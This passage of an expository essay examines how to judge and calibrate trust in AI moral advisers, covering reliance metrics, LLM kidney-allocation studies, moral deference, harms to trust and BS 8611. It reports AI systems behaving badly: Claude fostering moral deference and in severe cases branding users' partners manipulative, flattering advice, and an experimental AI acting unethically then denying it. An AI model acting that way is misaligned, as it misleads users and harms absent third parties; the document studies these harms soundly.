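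The nurse gets 79 answers right with advice, compared with 70 without it. But the adviser alone gets 80, so the nurse would have done slightly better by always following it. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and the AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, so the nurse's reliance narrowly fails to meet their definition.

Researchers need both rates because a person who always follows the adviser scores 100% on accepting correct advice and 0% on resisting incorrect advice, while a person who never follows it scores the reverse. Changing an adviser can also improve one rate while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples were more likely to accept correct advice than people who saw explanations without them. They were also worse at resisting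 incorrect advice than people who saw no explanation.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the sixteen reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. The second figure means that they gave in to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost exactly as often as they accepted right advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants seem to have switched in a little under a third of disagreements whether or not the AI was right.

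Other participants also saw which words had most influenced the AI. They switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, so the explanations may have helped them a little to tell the two apart. But explanations don't reliably help people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode incorrect advice 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them.

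### The same behaviour under two standards

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, ten of which used relative AI reliance as a measure. That measure and the others they describe all depend on knowing the right answer. Researchers can check a record of whether a hotel review is fake, but no such record exists for a contested ethical choice.

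Suppose the nurse's question had been which patient *should* get the last intensive-care bed, and one ethicist's answers had produced the table above. A second ethicist gives the same answers as the first wherever the nurse and the adviser agreed, but the opposite answers in the thirty cases where they differed. By the second ethicist's answers, the nurse accepted right advice in only 3 of 10 cases and resisted wrong advice in only 8 of 20. The rates fall from 60% and 70% to 30% and 40%, though the nurse's decisions are the same. The first ethicist would say the nurse is fairly good at judging advice, while the second would say the nurse does worse than tossing a coin.

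To show that people over-rely on moral advice, as Krügel and colleagues claimed, researchers therefore need a standard for judging the advice as well as evidence that it influenced people. One possible standard is agreement with the user's own values, but an adviser who flatters the user can seem to meet it. Researchers have several other substitutes for a correct answer.

### Checking the facts behind a choice

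A hospital can at least check the forecasts behind an ethical recommendation. If an adviser gives each of a hundred patients an 80% chance of living five years with a new kidney, about eighty should be alive five years later. The hospital can also calculate the two rates of appropriate reliance for the forecasts alone.

Accurate forecasts are not evidence about an adviser's priorities, and even choosing what to forecast is partly an ethical decision. Two advisers could both forecast perfectly and still rank patients differently. One that predicts five-year survival may rate a patient of thirty and one of sixty about the same, while one that predicts years of life gained will usually favour the younger.

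A good record may even make calibration worse if people take it as evidence that the adviser is moral, as Myers and Everett's participants inferred morality from intelligence. The test is more useful when an adviser fails it, because a recommendation that depends on bad forecasts doesn't deserve trust, whatever values went into it.

### Clear cases and the kidney study

Testers can also use cases on which nearly everyone agrees. For example, an adviser would fail if it recommended giving a kidney to the patient who would benefit less, had waited less time and had no other claim to it. Testers hope that an adviser that gets the clear cases right will also deserve trust in the hard ones.

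In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine LLMs to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, using scenarios that people had already answered in earlier studies. The models chose the same patient as people did when more than 90% of people agreed, but when people were divided, most models often chose the patient the majority had turned down. The models gave more weight to how many years of life a patient would gain and how many hours the patient would work after the transplant, while people cared more about time on the waiting list.

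Another part of the study compared eight types of patient, who were young or old, drank rarely or often, and were otherwise healthy or had had cancer. The models and 289 human participants ranked the same two types highest and the same two lowest. For the other four, people generally put age ahead of drinking, while many of the models put drinking first. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of health or drinking habits. People sometimes preferred an older patient if the younger one drank often and had had cancer.

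Clear cases can't reveal such differences because all the considerations in them support the same choice. A patient who is younger and healthier and drinks less will be chosen whatever weight an adviser gives to age, health and drinking. Advisers with very different priorities can therefore all get perfect scores.

The study shows that agreement in easy cases is poor evidence of agreement in hard ones. It doesn't prove that the models were wrong where they differed from the human participants, who were mostly from Western countries and had no specified medical training. A view held by 55% of them can't be treated as the correct answer.

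Agreement about one part of a case can mislead people in a similar way. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested twelve newer models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In its scenarios, one of two patients had a habit, such as heavy drinking, that may have contributed to their kidney disease. The models and an earlier sample of people gave almost identical ratings of that patient's responsibility for the habit (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5). But 67.6% of people gave the available kidney to the patient without the habit, while the models did so in only 9.4% of answers with extended reasoning and 24.7% without it. The models mostly chose at random instead.

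Hosseini and colleagues warn that a doctor who saw the model's view of responsibility might expect its recommendation to follow from that view, and so be too confident that the model shared the doctor's values. The doctor would do better to test the model on complete decisions.

### Why unwarranted confidence prevents calibration

Dickerson and colleagues also gave the models the option of flipping a coin. People chose this option fairly often across the scenarios, while the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models but still much less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

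Users can adjust their trust from case to case only if they have some sign of which cases are doubtful. An adviser might make ten recommendations in the same firm tone, when nearly every thoughtful person would agree with eight of them but opinion on the other two is evenly split. A user who can't tell which two are doubtful has to treat all ten alike, and will either trust the eight too little or the two too much. If the adviser marked the two as doubtful, the user could accept the other eight and take those two to a colleague.

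The models also gave far more uniform answers than people. When there was no coin, people chose against the majority 17% of the time, while individual models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence, because the researchers asked each model the same questions sixty times and compared its answers with those of a crowd. One person with firm opinions might also give the same answer sixty times. Dickerson and colleagues reply that the comparison is realistic because a hospital would consult a single system repeatedly. They are right about the effect on patients. Someone who narrowly loses under one surgeon's priorities might win under another's, but would lose every time if all the surgeons followed the same model.

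The rate at which people choose a coin flip isn't an ideal target, though. Hosseini suggests that people may choose the coin to avoid being responsible for the outcome (Fetzer 2026, *Who gets the kidney?*, an article from Penn State University). A person can be fairly sure who should get the kidney and still not want to make the choice.

Training a model to express doubt is also not enough. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on thirty decisions by each of 132 people. The models got better at predicting those people's other decisions, by up to about 20 percentage points, and began to express indecision by flipping coins. But more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Expressions of indecision that match people's own so poorly would not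 help users and might mislead them.

The newer models in Hosseini and colleagues' study chose at random most of the time. This probably reflected a definite view that both patients should have an equal chance, not indecision. The models rated it unfair to allocate the kidney according to a patient's habits (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people). When models with extended reasoning rated the patient highly responsible and then chose at random, they usually acknowledged the responsibility in their written reasoning but put equal treatment first. Hosseini and colleagues found the same preference when they called the option "flip a coin". They attribute the contrast with the earlier study to their scenarios, in which the patients differed only in the habit.

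A coin flip can express either doubt or a firm belief in equal chances, so researchers should ask about confidence separately. Dickerson and colleagues recommend that advisers show several plausible recommendations with a frequency for each. For example, an adviser could say that about 55% of people would choose the first patient, which researchers can check with a survey. The user would then know how contested the choice is, though not which side is right.

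### Panels of experts

A hospital could have ten surgeons, nurses and ethicists decide the same cases, then count an adviser's answer as right when it matches the majority's. Experts may notice things that other people miss, such as how a rule about alcohol would affect patients who are trying to stop drinking.

But experts also disagree about the hardest cases, and Turek defined difficult decisions for In the Moment as those on which experts disagree. If the panel splits six to four, an adviser that sides with the four is marked wrong. The hospital could count only cases where at least nine of the ten agree, but then it would again be testing only clear cases. The result also depends on who chooses the panel. Ten surgeons might give more weight to survival than a panel that included patients who had waited years for a kidney, and nobody could tell which panel was better without already knowing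 how much survival should count.

A panel is better suited to ruling answers out than to confirming them, because a six-to-four majority doesn't make an answer correct. If none of the ten experts would defend a recommendation, that is a strong reason to distrust it. If four would, the adviser could report the split and leave the choice to the doctor. Using the panel this way gives the doctor some protection against bad advice.

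### The person's own later judgement

People may be the best judges of advice about their own lives once they have had time to reflect. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to move an ailing parent into a home could answer the question again six months later, after talking to the parent and the rest of the family. If they then think the advice was wrong, they followed it too readily by this standard. The standard allows for differences in people's values without relying on their first reaction being right.

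Advice can change the judgement people use to evaluate it. In the research on ChatGPT's advice about sacrificing one person to save five, many participants apparently came to believe that they had always held the view they had just read. People also like to think they chose well, especially when they can't undo the choice. A persuasive adviser could therefore be rated highly because it changed its users' minds.

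An experiment could test whether following advice leads people to approve of it. Suppose researchers randomly split 200 people who have been offered a promotion, advising half to accept and half to decline, and 80% of each group later call the advice right. Because the groups were alike to begin with, some of this approval must come from the advice itself or from living with its results, unless either choice would have suited most people.

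Judgements can also change without any advice. Dickerson and colleagues took their contested kidney cases from research on whether people's moral preferences stay the same over time, and they describe preferences in such cases as unstable. A later judgement isn't always wiser, since a person may be more tired or more bitter after six months. The decision also affects people other than the user. A parent who hated the care home may disagree with the son or daughter who is satisfied with the decision, and a patient who died waiting for a kidney can't give a later judgement.

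### Good answers and good reasons

An adviser can reach a good answer for a bad reason. For example, it might recommend treating an injured child before an adult with a sprained wrist only because the child's name comes first in the alphabet, in which case its next recommendation could be terrible. Reasons matter for trust because they help people predict what an adviser will do in cases nobody has tested.

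Researchers who evaluate LLMs now separate moral performance, which means giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means giving them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) attributes the distinction to Haas and colleagues, who also describe a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Haas and colleagues raise two further difficulties in their plan for evaluating competence. Moral judgement depends on many interacting considerations, some of which turn out to be irrelevant, and a model may answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one.

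One method is to check whether a model identifies the relevant considerations. Kilov and colleagues compared models with ethicists on how they identified, weighed and combined the morally relevant features of cases. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that recent papers overstated models' weaknesses because their tests didn't draw out all the analysis the models could give. When leading models wrote rubrics (lists of points that a good analysis of a case should cover), they included 83% to 89% of the considerations in rubrics written by people.

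That is impressive coverage, but a list of considerations doesn't settle how to weigh them. Two advisers could mention each patient's age, children and time on the waiting list and still recommend different patients. The missing 11% to 17% could also include a consideration that decides a case.

Another method is to test consistency, since users have little basis for trusting an adviser that reverses its ranking of values for no reason. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests for transitivity, meaning that a model that puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience also puts honesty above obedience. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* similarly proposes testing the structure of a model's judgements before anyone decides which values it should have. These tests don't need a panel of experts.

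It is harder to find out whether the stated reasons influenced the decision. Keswani and colleagues report a review by Snoswell and colleagues, who found that evaluations of models' justifications mostly rely on surface checks or subjective ratings and don't test whether the reasoning supports the decision. A tester could check this by changing the facts of the case. If an adviser says it chose a patient because she has three children, the tester can remove that detail and change nothing else. If the recommendation stays the same, the children probably weren't the deciding reason. The tester can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the patient's name, and see whether the recommendation changes.

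Admitting uncertainty should also count as a reason to trust a model, as long as it does so in the right cases. Users learn no more about which questions are difficult from a model that adds "this is a difficult question" to every answer than from one that never does.

But even an adviser that does well on all these tests can have bad values. A triage adviser that put richer patients first could rank them consistently, list every medical consideration, give its true reasons and admit doubt when two patients were equally rich. The DeepSeek models' rule of always choosing the younger patient was also consistent. Tests of reasoning can't settle whether it is fair to count a patient's drinking against them, because people can argue carefully for either side.

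Users are unlikely to run such tests themselves. Park and colleagues cite evidence that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. Users are therefore especially likely to miss bad reasoning when they agree with the answer.

### Comparing an AI with a human of equal ability

Researchers may be able to detect miscalibrated trust without deciding which answers are right. *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction* (Kneer and Loi, 2025) proposes comparing people's trust in an AI with their trust in a human expert with the same relevant abilities. If a nurse rates their trust in a human adviser as 6 out of 7 and their trust in an equally able AI as 4, and trust should depend only on ability, at least one of the ratings must be wrong.

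Kneer and Loi ran experiments with 1,276 people in five areas where AI is in use. About half the participants trusted the AI and the human equally when their abilities were equal, though this varied considerably between areas. A finding about trust in one kind of adviser may therefore not apply to another.

Someone can trust a human and an AI adviser equally without that trust being calibrated. If they rate both at 6 when each is right only half the time, they trust both too much. Comparing the ratings can detect a bias for or against machines, but it can't show how much trust either adviser deserves.

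Trusting a human adviser more than an AI isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Kneer and Loi's participants held human agents more responsible for harm than AI agents, and blamed the AI agents' supervisors more than the humans' supervisors. A patient may reasonably prefer an adviser who has to answer for a bad decision, even if the human and the AI would make bad decisions equally often. Baier would add that the human could have goodwill towards the patient.

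For ethical advice, the hardest part is establishing that the human and the AI are equally able. Researchers can match them on how well they forecast survival, but to match them on moral judgement they would need to know how often each is right. They can compare a human and an AI that give identical advice, as Landes and colleagues did with a philosopher and ChatGPT, but one shared answer doesn't show that the two would do equally well on the next dilemma. Comparing trust in the two is therefore most useful alongside the other tests. If an AI and a human have made equally good forecasts, reasoned equally consistently and stayed within the range of answers that a panel would accept, a large gap in trust needs an explanation.

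### Whether people should defer to anyone on moral questions

All these tests assume that people may rely on a moral adviser if it is good enough. Some philosophers object to moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because a human or machine adviser holds it. Suppose a man stops eating meat only because a wise friend tells him it is wrong. He may be right, but he doesn't understand why, so he can't explain his decision to his family or work out whether the rule covers oysters. Something seems to be missing here that isn't missing when he takes the friend's word for a train time. He also remains responsible for what he does, and "my friend said so" is a poor answer to someone he has wronged. On this view, even a perfect adviser should only help people think through moral questions for themselves.

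However, deferring seems right in many everyday cases. A manager who is furious with an employee asks a calm colleague whether it would be fair to dismiss him. The colleague says no. The manager still can't see why, but remembers having been unfair when angry before, and so waits. If the manager had insisted on thinking independently, the employee would have lost his job. When a mistake would mostly hurt other people, avoiding it can matter more than understanding the decision straight away. The manager can still ask the colleague to explain, and may understand the next day.

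The reply is convincing, but it depends on the manager having good reason to think the colleague's judgement is better. They have worked together for years, and the manager has seen the colleague treat people fairly despite disliking them. The colleague also knows the employee and will have to face him afterwards. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question tells it one side of the story and gets a fluent answer that might sound just as firm if the case were evenly balanced. Tests of the chatbot could supply some of the missing evidence, but they are least informative about contested choices.

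A system that advises millions of people also differs from a single colleague, because a thousand angry managers who ask the same model may all hear the same opinion, while a thousand colleagues would give them a range. Dickerson and colleagues warn that reducing moral disagreement to a single answer can suppress minority views and make decisions harder to challenge.

People can avoid deferring to an adviser by asking for considerations and making up their own minds. This needs less trust, because they can judge each consideration for themselves. It may be harder than it sounds, though. Landes and colleagues found that advice without reasons moved participants nearly as far as advice with reasons. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements by similar amounts in response to either,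 so some people who think they are only consulting an AI are probably deferring to it.

People may also be most tempted to defer when they have least reason to. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* began with the puzzle of why people won't call a justified refusal to cooperate good or bad. The question of when people will let machines make judgements they hesitate to make themselves came to seem more interesting. People often hesitate because the considerations are closely balanced, and in those cases it is especially hard to show that an adviser deserves their trust.

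## What counts as a harm to trust

A harm to trust is damage that comes from misplacing, betraying or destroying trust, whether the user or someone else suffers it. For example, people who defer to an adviser on a close moral question may come to regret it, and so may others who have to live with the decision. Such harm doesn't always reduce trust, because someone can follow terrible advice and still trust the adviser as much as before.

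### Four harms

The simplest harm is misplaced trust that leads to a bad decision. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that some users had sent a partner, an ex-partner or a relative a message that Claude had drafted. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me", and some of the messages made a quarrel worse or led the other person to block the user. These users had let Claude speak for them in words that did not match what they felt, and nobody had tricked them into it.

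In a betrayal, someone exploits another's trust, as the hospital managers did with their secret cost rule. A programming error might have delayed the same patient just as long, but the managers had a reason to keep the rule in place. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the philosopher Katherine Hawley's view that it is reasonable to feel betrayed by someone who has broken a commitment, such as the managers' assurance that urgency came first.

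Well-documented betrayals by the makers of AI moral advisers are hard to find, but this is weak evidence that such betrayals are rare. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill points out that untrustworthy people have to disguise what they are doing, because a deception anyone can spot will fail. One of her examples is Bernard Madoff, a fraudulent financier whom experienced professionals trusted with billions. His clients misplaced their trust and he betrayed it, so the two harms can occur together.

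People can also lose trust that an adviser deserves, and then ignore good advice. O'Neill's example is the parents in Britain and Germany who refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly thought it more dangerous than measles. A nurse would make a similar mistake by ignoring an accurate triage adviser after seeing it make one error, and a patient with a heart attack might wait longer as a result.

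Spillover occurs when an adviser's failure damages trust in someone or something else. A patient who learns about the rigged ranking might stop trusting the nurse, whom the managers had also deceived, or might stay at home the next time she has chest pains.

The managers' one decision could cause all four harms. The betrayal and the delayed treatment happened while the nurses' trust was high. If the hospital surveyed the nurses only after the scheme was exposed, it would see their trust collapse and might wrongly think the damage had just begun.

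### Is losing trust always a harm?

O'Neill argues that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she rejects more trust as a goal and says that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim". She thinks organisations are wrong to treat a fall in trust as bad news in itself, as they often do, because polls measure people's attitudes and not whether anyone deserves them. In a British poll from 2007, 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists, but neither figure measures how often doctors or journalists lie.

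On this view, nurses who discover the secret cost rule and stop trusting the ranking have corrected an error. The harm came from their earlier, misplaced trust. A campaign that restored their trust without changing the software would put more patients at risk.

One objection is that even a justified loss of trust can hurt. The department would have to rank patients by hand on a busy night, and a person who learns that a chatbot's advice was bad may have nobody else to ask. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations in which users depended heavily on Claude, and estimated that in about a quarter of them the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected.

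These harms are real, but they come from having depended on a bad adviser with no alternative. Preserving the person's trust would only postpone them, and would probably lead to another bad decision or two. So the objection doesn't refute O'Neill's view, although a justified loss of trust can still do harm.

A loss of trust can also be only partly justified. O'Neill's *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002) gives the example of trusting a schoolteacher to teach a child arithmetic but not citizenship. If the triage adviser's urgency estimates were accurate, a nurse would have been right to reject its ranking but wrong to reject the estimates too.

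The harm also depends on what replaces the trust. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, distinguish distrust, in which a person believes the trustee may not act in their interest, from an absence of trust, in which they don't know what to believe. A nurse who is unsure about the advice will probably spend time checking the patient's record, while a nurse who distrusts the adviser may dismiss its advice unread, so that patients miss the benefit whenever the advice was right.

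O'Neill's test is hardest to apply when people disagree about the right answer. Suppose a medic stops trusting an adviser because it always favours saving the most lives. People who share that priority will think the medic has lost a good adviser, while those who reject it will think the medic was right to stop trusting it. Unless the adviser has made bad forecasts or served a hidden interest, the two groups may never agree on whether the medic lost anything.

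### How trust falls and recovers

Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Ethical AI*, studied forty teams, each with two people and an AI teammate. The teams completed three simulated missions. In each mission, the AI acted ethically or unethically and then offered an apology or a denial. Teams with an unethical AI had less trust in both the AI and the team as a whole. Neither apologies nor denials effectively restored trust.

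The AI's ethics were unrelated to the team's score, and the unethical AIs had shorter times, so the fall in trust wasn't just a reaction to poor results. A manager who looked only at the scores would not have noticed that anything was wrong.

*Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* reports on focus groups with participants in a similar study. They thought worse of the AI after its ethical violations, and its apologies and denials didn't repair the damage, but they felt it could still be trusted with tasks. They seem to have drawn the kind of distinction O'Neill draws about the schoolteacher.

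*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) used Malle and Ullman's questionnaire to measure performance trust and moral trust separately. Twenty-four people met a small humanoid robot controlled by a human operator, but technical problems left usable results for only fourteen. After the robot violated their trust, moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003), while the change in performance trust was not significant (p = 0.07). This doesn't establish that moral trust is more fragile, because with so few people performance trust could also have fallen substantially, and the researchers didn't compare the two falls directly. Overall trust rose again after the robot tried to repair it, but some of the recovery may have come with time, since everyone gave their final rating after the repair attempt.

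A fair comparison of competence errors and moral violations has to make them equally harmful. Otherwise people may react more strongly to a lie than to a mistake only because the lie did more damage. In *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021) proposed an experiment in which a robot on a search and rescue task would fail by the same amount, either through incompetence or through a moral violation. This design isolates the effect of the robot's motives, but participants would be searching for things rather than deciding what is right, so the results might not carry over to moral advice.

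The same caution applies to most research on repairing trust, which uses robots that make mistakes in practical tasks. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reviews this work and reports that an apology can help when people attribute an error to a lack of competence. Doubts about integrity are harder to remove. Esterwood and Robert tested several strategies over repeated violations and found that none fully repaired trust in a robot's integrity or brought trust back to its earlier level. Bai and Chen had a robot depart from a person's directions in a navigation task and then explain why. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside circumstances and least when it admitted a failure of integrity.

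Another review, in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), covers experiments in which apologies that accepted fault repaired trust better than denials, and some in which a denial was worse than no response. Apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as violations accumulate. Trust also falls more sharply after a robot breaks a promise than after a simpler attempt at repair fails.

People in these experiments mostly reacted sensibly, because an admission of bad motives is much better evidence of how a robot will behave in future than a blocked corridor is. But a company also benefits from this reaction when it blames outside circumstances for a fault in its own product.

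Calling all this "repair" also assumes that trust should return. If nobody fixes the adviser's fault, any trust its apology restores is misplaced. In Schelble and colleagues' experiment, the unethical AI misbehaved in all three missions, whatever it had said after the earlier ones. The participants who remained suspicious were right, so the failure of the apologies is a better result than it seems. A more useful experiment would have only some AIs change their behaviour after apologising, and test whether people could tell which ones had.

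### Spillover to other AI systems and to doctors

In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), participants learned about an immoral act by either an AI or a human. One AI's act changed how much moral agency and moral patiency (being owed moral treatment) they attributed to AIs in general. In a study where the individual stood out more as a character, a human's act had no such effect on judgements of humans in general. The experiments measured moral attributions, not trust, so they only indirectly support the idea that one AI's act can affect trust in AIs in general.

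O'Neill criticises commentators who make a similar leap by citing the auditors of Enron, the collapsed energy company, as if all auditors were like them. Generalising about AI is sometimes more reasonable. If thousands of hospitals run copies of one model, a fault in one copy is good evidence of the same fault in the others, but much weaker evidence about a system that another company built for another purpose. Spillover does harm when it reaches systems or people that don't share the fault.

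Patients may trust a doctor less for using AI, even if the AI has done nothing wrong. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* reports a randomised online survey experiment in which mentioning that a doctor used AI reduced people's trust in the doctor, both as a professional and as a person, and made them less inclined to seek the doctor's help. Trust was highest when the doctor explicitly rejected AI. The effect was similar across parties, ages and levels of education, although the researchers had expected Republicans to react more strongly.

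This experiment was about diagnosis. Patients might mind more if a doctor consulted AI about whether to stop treatment, since they may think that decision needs a person's judgement. Or they might mind less if they thought the doctor would still make the decision.

Patients in focus groups about AI for heart disease were much more relaxed. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* reports that most said their opinion of their doctor wouldn't change, and many took the use of AI as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. The two results may differ because these patients were thinking about doctors they knew, some of whom had treated them for many years. O'Neill notes that someone can have little trust in bank managers as a group but a lot in their own. The patients were also only predicting their reactions, and their trust could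 still change in practice.

If AI improves a doctor's diagnoses, patients who avoid the doctor for using it have lost trust that the doctor deserves. The experiment also suggests that doctors who mention AI may lose patients' trust, so some may decide not to mention it. A patient who finds out later could reasonably feel betrayed.

### Deference on value judgements in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues' study is some of the best evidence from real use. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. In the study, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Someone's authentic values are seldom clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues measured "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects.

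The potential for distorted value judgements arises when a user hands moral judgements over to the AI. Claude Opus 4.5 sorted conversations from one week in December 2025 into four levels. The frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the study, except the first, which was calculated by subtracting the others from the total.

| Level | What happens in the conversation | Approximate frequency |
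|---|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user clarify their own values, or the subject doesn't come up | 98% |
| Mild | The user occasionally asks the AI's opinion on values but keeps authority | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgement, for example by saying they trust only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |

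These rates are low partly because about 40% of the conversations involved software development, where people rarely defer to Claude on moral questions. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users typically asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely disputed the answer.

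The exact rates deserve some caution. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human rating on all but the severe ones. The figure shows that the classifier rarely made large errors, but it is much weaker evidence that the classifier could tell moderate cases from mild ones.

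The study also did not establish whether Claude's verdicts were right. If Claude tells a woman that her partner's behaviour is abusive, believing it may make her much safer. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't disempowering in itself, but they hold that an AI which replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering the user, however good its intentions. People who think that some values are simply worse than others may disagree. If a chatbot talked a man out of a prejudice he sincerely held, they might see moral progress, even though under this definition the chatbot risked disempowering him.

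Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, including those involving value judgements, received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user had actually adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own or acted against their values, but it remained above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

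The low ratings partly result from the method, because expressions of regret were among the signs used to identify a distorted judgement or action, and people who say they regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative. These users had apparently been harmed by misplaced trust without noticing it, so their ratings did not reveal it. Ratings are also limited because few users give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more reserved reply.

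Training models simply to earn thumbs up might therefore encourage deference. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies and used the model's scores to pick from up to 32 answers to each. The picked answers were disempowering about as often as those picked without the model. Training with this preference model probably wouldn't make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't solve it either.

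In the conversations that users rated, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude's behaviour may have changed, users may have grown more comfortable raising personal troubles, or different people may have started giving ratings. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### People who never chose the adviser

Claude's value judgements in these conversations were most often about somebody in the user's life. In some severe cases, it called a user's partner "manipulative" or "narcissistic" and said the user must leave. The partner couldn't give their side, and may never have learned that an AI had a part in the break-up.

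Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment as something that happens to the user. A man who knows all the facts, sincerely values revenge and gets an AI's help to humiliate his sister would not count as disempowered, although she would have suffered a serious harm. The study also filtered out conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because it was designed to find out when AI weakens users. Its rates therefore don't measure how often AI advice harms other people.

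Such harm could be common, because people often ask AI for help with work that matters to others. In a study that Anthropic (2026) describes, Stanford University researchers found that more than half of Claude conversations involved tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction, and people usually adapted what Claude wrote. This control protects users fairly well, but it protects other people only as far as the user knows and cares about their interests.

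An unconscious casualty can't refuse the triage software that a medic trusts, and a civilian near a military target may not know that an AI adviser is involved. Even conscious patients have little choice if the nearest emergency department uses an AI adviser. O'Neill observes that people's actions are poor evidence of trust when they have no alternative, so a hospital can't infer from patients' attendance that they trust its software.

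A hospital could at least ask people in its area about the adviser's priorities before they need treatment. Few would know whether they would later need urgent care or be asked to wait, so they could more easily consider both positions. This wouldn't amount to consent from each patient, and a minority would still be subject to priorities they had opposed. Consulting everyone affected is even harder when a user asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister, because the chatbot can't contact her. It can say that it has heard only one side, and it can avoid judging her character from a complaint alone.

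The user's trust can increase the danger to others, because a nurse who trusts the adviser and so checks fewer records is less likely to notice a patient it has ranked wrongly. A hospital that measured only the nurse's trust would record an improvement.

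## How risk assessments record and weigh harm to trust

A hospital can look for harms like these before it installs an adviser. In a risk assessment, a team lists what could go wrong, judges how likely and how serious each problem is, and decides what to do about it. Engineers have long assessed physical dangers this way. An ethical risk assessment adds dangers such as deception, humiliation and loss of privacy, and can also cover harm to trust.

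### British Standard BS 8611

British Standard BS 8611 is a guide to designing and using robots ethically. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, call it almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. The first edition was BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), BSI being the British standards body. It defines three terms:

- **Ethical harm** is anything that could damage people's psychological well-being, or the well-being of society and the environment.
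- An **ethical hazard** is a potential source of ethical harm.
- An **ethical risk** is the probability of ethical harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to a hazard.

In the example of the triage adviser, the secret cost rule is the hazard. A patient who waits three hours and feels disregarded has suffered an ethical harm. The risk depends on how many patients the adviser ranks and how far it moves them down the list.

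The word "severity" in the third definition describes the exposure, not the harm. Taken literally, the definition gives a moment's embarrassment and a breakdown the same ethical risk if they are equally likely. An assessor therefore needs to record separately how bad the harm would be.

The 2016 edition lists 20 hazards in four groups. Stahl (2018), in *Pflegeroboter*, names them roughly as follows. The total is 20 if you count intentional and unintentional deception separately.

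| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Societal | Loss of trust; deception, intentional or unintentional; anthropomorphisation (treating robots as human); privacy and confidentiality; lack of respect for cultural diversity; robot addiction; employment |
| Application | Misuse; unsuitable divergent use; dehumanisation of people in their relationships with robots; inappropriate "trust" of a human by a robot; self-learning systems that exceed their remit |
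| Commercial and financial | Appropriation of legal responsibility and authority; employment issues; equality of access; learning by partly autonomous robots; informed consent |
| Environmental | Environmental awareness in robots and appliances; environmental awareness in operations and applications |

BS 8611 puts loss of trust first among the societal hazards. A hazard is a source of harm, so the standard treats lost trust as a cause of harm, not as a harm in its own right. This fits the case of a patient who reads about a faulty adviser and then stays at home with chest pains. It fits less well when nurses stop trusting a rigged ranking, because their loss of trust protects patients.

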